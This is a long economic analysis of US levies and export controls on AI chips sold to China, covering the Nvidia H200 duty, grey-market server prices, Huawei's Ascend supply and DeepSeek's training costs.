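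The tax would have to be about 15.6 per cent of a project's cost to cancel the advantage that a 25 per cent tariff gives to building abroad. While the data centre exemption lasts, building abroad has no such advantage, and the tax would only be a new cost. If a developer ran a quarter of its computing in new foreign data centres and paid the full 15.6 per cent tax through its rent, its development costs would rise by about 2.4 per cent. It could avoid some of this by renting from foreign-owned operators, since Trump spoke only of American companies. That would leave fewer of the world's data centres under American ownership, which seems to be the opposite of what he wants.

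Bringing the projects home could be more expensive than the tax. Voters in 13 states backed limits on data centres in 52 of 53 ballot measures in 2026, according to a Ballotpedia count reported by Bragg. The Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines the day before Trump spoke, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, but the House had yet to vote on it. If companies could not build abroad and communities would not let them build at home, AI developers would have fewer chips to rent and pay more for each.

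## The American government's cut of chip sales to China

In practice, the 25 per cent tariff on AI chips applies only to sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. It replaced an August 2025 deal in which Nvidia and AMD promised the American government 15 per cent of their Chinese revenue from weaker chips. The companies have sold few chips under either arrangement, mainly because the Chinese government kept most of them out. By late 2026 Nvidia had disclosed $2.4 billion of licensed sales, about 2 per cent of one quarter's revenue, and had then stopped shipping to China.

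### From a ban to a 15 per cent share

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could sell to China under the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. This left Nvidia with stock and purchase commitments it could not use, and Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February* puts the write-off at $4.5 billion. That is about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter of the ban. The company reported a gross margin of 60.8 per cent for that quarter, compared with 75.0 per cent a year later.

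The administration reversed itself in July but delayed the licences. On 6 August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed with President Trump that the company would pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China, and AMD accepted the same terms. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, says that Trump first asked for 20 per cent and that the Commerce Department approved the licences two days after the deal, but Fortune (2025) dates the first licences to July.

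Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2025 and left them out of its forecast for the next one. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late August that the government had not published a regulation to put the 15 per cent cut into effect. One Wall Street firm had estimated that the deal would bring the government about $2 billion, which implies roughly $13 billion of sales. Huang described China as a $50 billion opportunity (Fortune, 2025), and 15 per cent of that would be $7.5 billion.

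### Taxing an export when it enters the country

Article I of the Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Tax Policy Center considers the 15 per cent payment an export tax, and so apparently unconstitutional. Neither the companies nor the administration called it a tax, perhaps to imply that the payments were voluntary. That defence is weak if a company can't get a licence without paying. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the government from charging a fee to process a licence application.

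Calling the payment a fee for a service would not help much either. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a federal harbour charge on exports because it depended on the cargo's value, not on how much the exporter used the harbour. A charge of 15 per cent of a chip's price has the same flaw. The government might do better to argue that the ban does not cover chips that go straight to China from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, because they never leave an American state. It is an open question whether that argument is correct.

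The 2026 arrangement moves the charge to a point where the government clearly has the power to tax. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The following month BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began to review applications case by case. Each chip now follows this route:

1. Nvidia brings the chip from Taiwan to the United States.
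2. The importer pays a duty of 25 per cent of the chip's customs value. The tariff's exceptions cover only uses inside the country.
3. An independent laboratory tests the chip's performance.
4. Nvidia exports it under licence to an approved Chinese buyer. The government doesn't refund the duty.

The licence requires the laboratory test, and White & Case point out that the test also brings the chip into the United States, which triggers the tariff.

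The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil under Section 232, the law behind the chip tariff. A challenger could still make a good argument that the chip tariff is in effect a tax on exports. It treats chips that nobody in the United States will use as "entered for consumption". Its exceptions spare nearly all the chips that stay in the country, so in practice it falls on those that leave. A challenger could also argue that the tariff doesn't serve Section 232's purpose of protecting the country from harmful imports, because a chip that stops briefly at a laboratory doesn't make American industry more dependent on Taiwan. But the obvious challenger is the importer who pays the duty, and a chip company that needs export licences has good reason not to sue.

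### Who pays the 25 per cent

The table shows the two extremes for each levy, using the example of a chip that sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make. The chip's gross margin of 75 per cent is close to Nvidia's 74.8 per cent for the quarter to October 2026.

| Levy | Who bears it | Buyer pays | Government gets | Nvidia's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $30,000 | $0 | $22,500 |
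| 15% of revenue | Nvidia | $30,000 | $4,500 | $18,000 |
| 15% of revenue | Buyer | $35,300 | $5,300 | $22,500 |
| 25% import duty | Nvidia | $30,000 | $6,000 | $16,500 |
| 25% import duty | Buyer | $37,500 | $7,500 | $22,500 |

If Nvidia bears the duty, it cuts its own price to $24,000 and the duty brings the total back to $30,000. Its gross profit would still be more than twice what the chip cost to make, so it would rather pay the duty than lose the sale, provided it had no other customer for the chip. If the government instead took a quarter of the $30,000 in revenue, Nvidia would lose $7,500, a third of its gross profit.

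The chip seller had plenty of other customers in 2026. When the number of chips is fixed and a levy applies to only one country, that country's buyers bear most of the levy if they account for a small part of world demand. If China accounted for a tenth of the change in world demand when prices change, Chinese buyers would pay nine tenths of the levy.

Prices inside China also suggest that buyers could afford the duty. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that an eight-chip H200 server was on offer there for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. That is at least $112,500 per chip, twice the $56,250 in ChinaTalk's figures, and the difference is more than seven times the largest duty in the table. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university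 procurement result in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, about $66,000. This evidence is limited, since the server price was only a quote and the university bought only two cards. Still, a Chinese company with permission to import H200s at the official price would probably pay the duty readily.

Chinese chipmakers benefit from the duty if Nvidia passes it on to buyers, but not if Nvidia absorbs it. Suppose a domestic chip does 60 per cent of the work of an H200. Ignoring the cost of electricity and of rewriting software, a buyer should prefer it at any price below 60 per cent of the H200's. If an H200 sells for $30,000 before the duty, that ceiling is $18,000. If the buyer pays the duty in full, it rises to $22,500. Huawei and its domestic rivals could charge 25 per cent more for the same chip, just as if Beijing had put its own tariff on Nvidia.

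This assumes that the duty applies to the price the Chinese buyer pays, which may not be true. American customs law normally values goods at the price in the sale that brought them into the country. For a chip that Nvidia imports for testing, that could be the price Nvidia paid its manufacturers. An H100 costs about $5,300 to make, so a 25 per cent duty on that amount would be $1,325, or roughly 4 per cent of the final price.

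### What reached China

Nvidia received a licence in February 2026 for a small number of H200s. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, described H200 exports as "minimal" in July. Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* on 19 September that the licensed chips still weren't moving.

Washington had by then approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Chinese companies also need Beijing's permission to import the chips. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told several companies they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training, and that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. According to CNA, several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each,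 and small quantities have arrived through intermediaries.

Two people familiar with the matter said in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval. If that is right, the delay costs about $12 billion a year in lost rent. This assumes that customers would use each chip 85 per cent of the time and pay $2.74 an hour, the price smaller cloud companies were charging for an H100 in October.

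On 17 November Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier over personal conduct, including an affair with a woman under investigation in connection with chip smuggling, and Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips abroad the day before the announcement. Either event may have played a part. But Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping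 Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The figures for sales and for the Hong Kong stockpile are hard to reconcile. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each. For 600,000 chips, it would be $4,000 each, less than an H200 costs to make. Most of the stockpile must therefore have been sold in another period or not sold at all. Nvidia (2026) reports $7.9 billion of revenue in the quarter to July from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong, but this doesn't measure H200 exports because it covers every product and includes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

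The government's revenue also has to be estimated. A 25 per cent duty on $2.4 billion of sales comes to at most $600 million, or $480 million if the sales figure already included the duty. If the chips were valued at their manufacturing cost for customs, the duty would be about $100 million. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that the $2.4 billion is not for the H200 alone. Part of it may have come from H20s, which are not subject to the duty because they are too weak to fall within its performance bands.

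The Hong Kong stockpile could raise the total a good deal, because the duty is due when a chip enters the United States, before any Chinese buyer takes delivery. If all 600,000 chips went through American testing, the government would have collected $4.5 billion if they were valued at $30,000 each, or $800 million if they were valued at manufacturing cost. Beijing's refusal to let them in would not entitle anyone to a refund.

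Nvidia's investors had little reason to count on this trade. The company assumed no revenue from data centre chips in China in its last three quarterly forecasts, including the $130 billion forecast Mint reported for the quarter after October. The $2.4 billion came on top of a forecast of $108 billion. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

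### Whether a levy can replace a security control

The main objection to both deals is that they let companies pay to sell chips the government had restricted for security reasons. If an H200 would help the Chinese military, it would help just as much after Nvidia had paid the duty, and if it would not, the government has no security reason to restrict it. The history of the H20 makes the objection harder to answer, because the administration banned the chip in April, said in July that it would allow sales, and by August was asking for money. Trump said he had told Huang, "I want you to pay us something."

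The government replies that the licence conditions protect security, regardless of the duty's effect. Nvidia may not ship China more than half the quantity it ships to customers in the United States, exports must not take manufacturing capacity away from American buyers, and customers must pass checks. Kessler argued in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials also stress that they still block some chip sales. Nvidia lobbied to export its newer Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

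That is a fair description of the rules, but it leaves the levy with no security purpose. An economist could defend a tax on dangerous exports, like a tax on pollution, if it were set at the value of the expected harm. Such a tax would depend on a chip's computing power and its buyer, whereas the 25 per cent duty is based on customs value, and a university pays the same rate as a company that works with the army. The duty is also too small to discourage many buyers when servers sell inside China for twice their usual price.

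Even the small quantities of chips that reached China matter, because a company with 10,000 H200s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations, or about 11 million chip-hours, in under seven weeks. If the buyer paid all of the duty on those chips, it would add $75 million to the servers' price of about $560 million. An extra 13 per cent will rarely deter a company that can afford the servers.

The Tax Policy Center also worries that a government which earns money from a company's sales will favour that company over its competitors, or grant exceptions to firms with political influence. The revenue alone seems unlikely to cause the first problem, at least for now, because even $4.5 billion is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the federal government's annual revenue. Nvidia makes between $16,500 and $22,500 on each chip in the example, two to three times what the government gets, so most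 of the financial pressure to approve sales comes from the seller. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision. Lawmakers in both parties have objected to the results, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang argued that American companies should sell to China rather than give up a huge market to Chinese rivals. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding it would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips also write their software for them, which makes switching harder, and each sale deprives Huawei of revenue it could spend on developing better chips.

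The levy works against this strategy. If the buyer pays it, Nvidia's chips become more expensive relative to domestic ones, and the Tax Policy Center expects the levy to encourage China to make its own. The strategy also needs Beijing to cooperate, and Beijing has chosen to admit a limited number of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while reserving inference for domestic processors. This gives Chinese developers much of the benefit of the American chip while guaranteeing Huawei a market.

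The case for selling chips to China depends partly on how far behind Chinese chipmakers are. Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind". If so, an H200 is worth a great deal to a Chinese developer, the security case against selling it is strong, and Huawei could not take the market soon. The dependence argument is more persuasive if Chinese chips are nearly as good, because an American refusal would then deny developers little and send their business to a capable rival. In an interview reported by CNA, Trump suggested that Washington could permit Blackwell exports two or three years from now, after newer chips have overtaken them. This approach depends on the United States exporting chips that are useful enough to attract Chinese buyers but too old to let China catch up.

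Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. The orders have a combined list price of over $35 billion, nearly fifteen times the value of the licensed Hopper sales. A card weak enough to comply should also fall well below the tariff's performance bands, so the government would get no cut of these sales.

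## Export controls and what computing costs Chinese developers

Chinese companies have ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards because American export controls block the stronger ones. The controls, which began in October 2022, raise the cost of computing in China, but no government collects the difference. By December 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States bars from China, sold there for about $3 million, compared with $500,000 to $1.2 million in America. Only a small part of China's computing comes at that price, so the controls raise the average cost by far less, and the average increase is much harder to measure.

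### How a ban works as a price

A tariff sets the charge and lets the number of chips adjust. A ban that leaks, or a quota, limits the number of chips and lets the price adjust. If only so many B300s reach China, their price there rises until buyers want no more than that. Economists express the result as the tariff that would have had the same effect on buyers:

tariff equivalent = price inside ÷ price outside − 1

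For a B300 server, this is between 150 and 500 per cent, depending on which American price is correct. The duty on an H200 bound for China is 25 per cent.

A government collects the revenue from a tariff, but when export controls make chips scarce, the extra money buyers pay goes to middlemen, smugglers and anyone who already owns the chips. A trader quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* claimed that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month.

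A developer that refuses to pay the premium is still worse off, in ways that a price index doesn't capture. It can go without the chips and train a smaller model later, buy chips that do less work for the money, or assign engineers to get more out of the hardware it has.

If a developer gets a tenth of its computing at five times the world price and the rest at the world price, it pays 1.4 times the world price on average (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1). With computing at 60 per cent of its budget, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, its cost of developing AI rises by 24 per cent, twice the effect of a 25 per cent levy on all its hardware.

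### The thresholds, from 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold. Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second, kept their processing speed the same, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800.

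A year later BIS closed that gap. According to The National Law Review, the new rule replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimetres. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the thresholds.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for data centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required |
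| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Licence, or an exception for exporters that notify BIS first |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence, or the same exception |

Without the density test, a customer could have bought many small, efficient chips and wired them together. With it, a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 avoids every row of the table only if its density is below 1.6. That takes more than 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, and standard chipmaking machines can print a single piece of only about 860. A chip just under 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimetres, which is possible. Nvidia designed the H20 within these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 on the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, for a density of 2.9. It gave Chinese buyers about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

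The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China to several dozen other countries, to keep chips from reaching China through them.

The December 2024 controls shifted the focus from chips to what goes into making them. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave the aim in its title. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists eight major changes, starting with high-bandwidth memory and then chipmaking equipment. The controls cover memory above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which in practice includes every type of high-bandwidth memory in production, according to SamMobile (2024). The six stacks in an H200 together deliver 4,800 gigabytes a second. At roughly 110 square millimetres a stack, that is about 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre,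 more than three times the limit.

Most of this memory comes from South Korea, so an ordinary American export rule would not cover it. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* lists two new foreign direct product rules, which apply American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Samsung therefore needs the American government's permission to ship the memory it makes in South Korea to China.

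CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a deliberate sequence in which Washington blocked the chips, then the tools for making them, then the components of the tools. Washington began restricting tools in October 2022, for logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, and later rules widened the list. One commenter told BIS that China would probably make its own advanced chips anyway, "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". BIS replied that the most advanced weapons depend on advanced chips. The two positions are compatible, since the controls were likely to add cost and delay.

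### What a banned chip sells for

Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) collects prices from Reuters, the *Financial Times* and the *South China Morning Post*. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) and The Insider's *WP* relay other prices, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives the October price. Every premium in the table is based on an assumed American price of $550,000.

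| Date | Price in China of a server with eight B300s | Premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4m yuan, about $0.6m | Close to zero | Freedom Bunker, TechNews |
| April 2026 | 7m yuan, about $1.0m | 80% | Freedom Bunker |
| June 2026 | Over 8m yuan, about $1.2m | 120% | Freedom Bunker |
| September 2026 | $2m | 260% | The Insider |
| October 2026 | $2.8m | 410% | Tom's Hardware |
| Early December 2026 | 22m yuan, about $3m | 450% | Freedom Bunker |

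In the first row, from the end of 2025, the chip cost about the same in China as in America, even though shipping it to China was as illegal then as it was a year later. The ban produced a premium only once enforcement tightened and demand grew. Wu, a Shenzhen trader, told *The Washington Post* that prices rise whenever Washington or Nvidia restricts supply. He also expected demand to become very low above a certain price, which he called bad for business.

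Reported American prices also vary. The *South China Morning Post* found listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimated $500,000 to $600,000. Server makers raised their prices sharply in 2026, which may explain part of the difference. The Chinese price is 2.5 times the highest American figure and six times the lowest.

Chinese quotes need even more caution. *The New York Post* could not verify the online listings it found, and people in the trade warned that many sellers might be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times. The best evidence for the general price level is that several newspapers found it separately. A *Washington Post* correspondent who asked around an electronics market in Shenzhen got quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in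 China*. These reports don't show how many servers sell at such prices.

A $3 million server costs $375,000 per chip. By the earlier chip-hour method, the owner needs about $16 an hour for each B300 to cover the hardware, building and power and earn a 10 per cent return over four years at 85 per cent use. American customers were renting the same chip for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to Freedom Bunker. A buyer would accept the higher cost only if it could not rent the chip elsewhere or expected to lose the right to do so.

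Old chips have become expensive too. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with the A100, by then more than five years old, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were repurposing gaming cards. If such a server holds eight chips, each costs about $10,000 at that price, or $2 per unit of TPP, compared with $7 for the H200 servers on offer in October. Buyers pay more for each unit of the H200's peak speed because it has better memory, uses less power for the same work and needs fewer connections.

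### How many chips get through

Estimates of the number of diverted chips vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024; its middle estimate was 140,000. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* describes the flow of Nvidia's best chips in 2026 as modest.

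Criminal cases give dollar figures for smuggling, though these are still allegations. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged the founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with smuggling servers worth $2.5 billion, according to Mint. The indictment does not name the company, which says it is cooperating. At $450,000 to $550,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy 36,000 to 44,000 chips.

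The Insider reported that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. That is an estimated 70,000 to 85,000 chips. American authorities have investigated the company over export violations, but the purchases alone are not evidence of diversion, because a data centre in Singapore could legally buy the chips and rent them out.

A dispute over one Chinese laboratory shows how little outsiders can confirm. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, signed a deal to rent 32 of these servers there. Moonshot disputes the documents. The servers' 256 chips would be worth about $96 million at December's grey-market price, but that is very few chips for a company that trains large models.

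Diversion can matter more than chip counts suggest. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million accelerators to China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, so 40,000 smuggled ones would add less than 2 per cent to that number. But a Blackwell B200 has at least 15 times the TPP of an H20, so 40,000 B200s would match more than 600,000 H20s in peak speed. They could also train a large model with far fewer connections between chips.

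### Huawei's Ascend chips

Most Chinese developers cannot rely on smuggled chips, so how much the controls raise their costs depends largely on the quality and supply of domestic ones. Huawei's Ascend line is the largest. OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* describes two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR, which has 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second, handles reading the user's prompt. The 950DT, with 144 gigabytes and 4,000 gigabytes a second, suits writing the answer, when the chip must reread the model's parameters for every word.

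Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT both perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. The 950DT has half the H200's processing speed, about the same amount of memory and 83 per cent of its bandwidth. It was due in the last quarter of 2026, more than two years after the H200 reached customers.

Wang Tao, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that each generation would roughly double the computing power of the one before. If it does, and "computing power" means TPP, the schedule in The Straits Times looks like this:

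| Chip | Planned launch | Implied TPP | Nearest Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | Half an H200 |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 16,000 | H200, from 2024 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 32,000 | Slightly below the B200, from 2024 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 64,000 | Well above the B200 |

On this schedule Huawei stays roughly three or four years behind Nvidia. It tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its clusters now have 8,192 chips, and it plans clusters of as many as 100,000. This works better for some tasks than for others, and it takes more electricity and networking equipment to get the same result.

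Limited supply is the bigger problem. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes Huawei's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up" at its annual conference. The company recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. With the shares from the earlier worked example, a 60 per cent rise in hardware prices would add up to 28 per cent to AI development costs for a developer that did all its computing on such chips (0.60 × 0.77 × 0.60).

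Two sets of estimates suggest that China is getting fewer accelerators than before. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026 and their share of the Chinese market to rise from 45 to nearly 90 per cent. This implies that the whole market will shrink by about 8 per cent (0.45 × 1.83 ÷ 0.90 = 0.915). The *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware put total supply in 2026 at no more than 3.5 million chips, compared with 4 million shipped in 2025 according to a separate count, and demand at far above 5 million. Huawei accounts for 1.6 million of the 2026 supply, twice its output in 2025.

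The comparison is imperfect because the chip counts come from different sources and treat an H20 and a B300 as equals. The sources disagree even about 2025, when Nvidia's market share was 55 per cent by one estimate and 40 per cent by the investment bank Bernstein's. But a shortfall of at least 1.5 million chips would be hard to attribute to these problems alone, and it fits the price increases for chips from the A100 to the Ascend.

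Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year to fill the gap in their chip supply. Orders for the RTX Pro 5500 exceed 6 million, about twice what Nvidia could make in 2027, and buyers may get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they first asked for. Nvidia's B300 has 3.4 times the memory and 5.7 times the bandwidth of the RTX Pro 5500.

### The memory bottleneck

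Memory limits Chinese output of AI chips at least as much as processors do. As of November 2026, no Chinese company could make high-bandwidth memory in volume. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory, has reportedly begun early trials of a recent type of high-bandwidth memory (Tom's Hardware, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*). Huawei designs its own for the 950 series but does not say who makes it.

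When the memory ban came in, TrendForce's *Latest US Rules Targeting Direct Export of HBM Will Hinder Development* (2024) predicted that Chinese chip designers would have to turn to domestic memory and that this would slow them down. The prediction has largely held up, but the effect was delayed. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million Samsung units in the month before the ban took effect, worth over $1 billion, or more than $140 each. If these were complete stacks, as the price suggests, and an accelerator uses six to eight, the stockpile would supply 900,000 to 1.2 million accelerators, compared with the 812,000 Huawei shipped in 2025. The ban may therefore have added very little to Chinese developers' costs in its first year and much more in its second, when the stockpile ran down.

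The shortage has made domestic memory very profitable. CXMT earned 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, mainly because memory prices rose everywhere. That money could help pay for the high-bandwidth memory that China lacks. BIS acknowledged in the 2023 rule that restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening, and said it had aimed the restrictions at goods that China did not yet make.

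### Engineers' time and the laboratories' complaints

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, the software platform most AI programs are written for. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has been in development for less time and supports fewer operations. A Chinese developer that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite and retune part of its software. It can reduce this work by telling Huawei which calculations its model uses most, so that Huawei can tune those first. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, is the leading example of a developer doing this.

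No one has published a figure for what Chinese developers spend on adapting their work to scarce or unfamiliar hardware. If a developer spent 30 per cent of its budget on staff, and a fifth of them did this work, it would take up 6 per cent of the budget. Some of that effort also benefits developers elsewhere, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods. At a context of a million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, DeepSeek's V4 model needs about 27 per cent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2. American developers can copy such techniques for free.

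Chinese developers describe computing as the constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. In the December 2025 technical report on V3.2, his researchers said the model's general knowledge was narrower because they had less total computing than the leading American laboratories. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on the next generation of models.

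These companies would like the controls lifted, so they have an incentive to complain. But the remarks about V3.2 came in a technical report, as an explanation of a weakness in the product, so lobbying seems an unlikely motive. The remarks also match the prices that Chinese buyers pay.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known evidence against the controls is a single number. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones, and reported that training had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800. The total has three parts:

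| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.33m |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.24m |
| Later training on instructions and feedback | 5,000 | $0.01m |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58m |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would supply that many hours in 57 days. The arithmetic is sound, and the technical report states that the estimate excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The $2 is an assumed rental rate, not a price DeepSeek paid.

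The full cost of developing V3 must have been much larger than that of its final training run. If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's research computing for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. Buying 2,048 accelerators with their servers, at $40,000 each, would have cost $82 million. Salaries would add to these costs. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions, but outsiders cannot check that estimate.

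DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until late 2023. V3's low training cost is therefore evidence about the gap in the 2022 rule, which BIS had closed before DeepSeek trained the model. It does not show that the controls had failed, as many commentators concluded in early 2025 on the grounds that a Chinese laboratory had matched American ones for so little.

V3's cost of $5.6 million was also close to what the general trend predicts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $6.6 million by December 2024. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did beat the trend, but by much less than the gap between $5.6 million and $40 million.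 Both the $40 million and the 2.8-fold estimates are uncertain enough that the real margin could be larger or zero.

V3 does not prove that the controls worked, either. DeepSeek put a lot of effort into getting around the H800's slow links, which shows that the restriction made development harder, but its success shows that the extra work was manageable at that scale. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted H100s.

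R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, cost $294,000 to train beyond the cost of V3, according to a paper by DeepSeek's researchers in *Nature* that September. V4, released in April 2026, is much larger. Its Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and uses 49 billion of them for each token, compared with 37 billion for V3. With the same amount of training text and equally efficient hardware, V4 Pro's final run would have cost about a third more than V3's, or $7.4 million at $2 an hour per chip. More text would raise the cost in proportion.

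DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Each has a TPP of 8,000, so together they would equal about 81,000 H200s in peak speed and have about 40 times the total TPP of the cluster that trained V3. Because DeepSeek needs so much hardware to serve its users, it depends on the supply of chips far more than a $5.6 million training run suggests. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times.

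### The gap in capability

Chinese models lag behind American ones, as one would expect if the controls work. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that models with openly published parameters were about three months behind the best models of any kind. The lag for open models is shorter partly because the early ones in the comparison included American models, such as Meta's.

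If compute needs fall threefold a year, the earlier formula for converting cost into time gives a seven-month lag for a developer whose compute costs 1.9 times as much as its rival's. That ratio looks plausible beside the prices above, but the lag may not be a reliable measure of what the controls cost.

The same formula fails when applied to Anthropic and MiniMax. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute, about 24 times MiniMax's $180 million. If compute alone determined a developer's lead, MiniMax would have been nearly three years behind, but its models were not that far behind. Followers learn from published methods, can train on the outputs of stronger models, and skip experiments that a leader has already tried. The lag therefore depends as much on how quickly ideas spread as on how many chips a company has, so a developer can have a small lag despite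 a large chip shortage.

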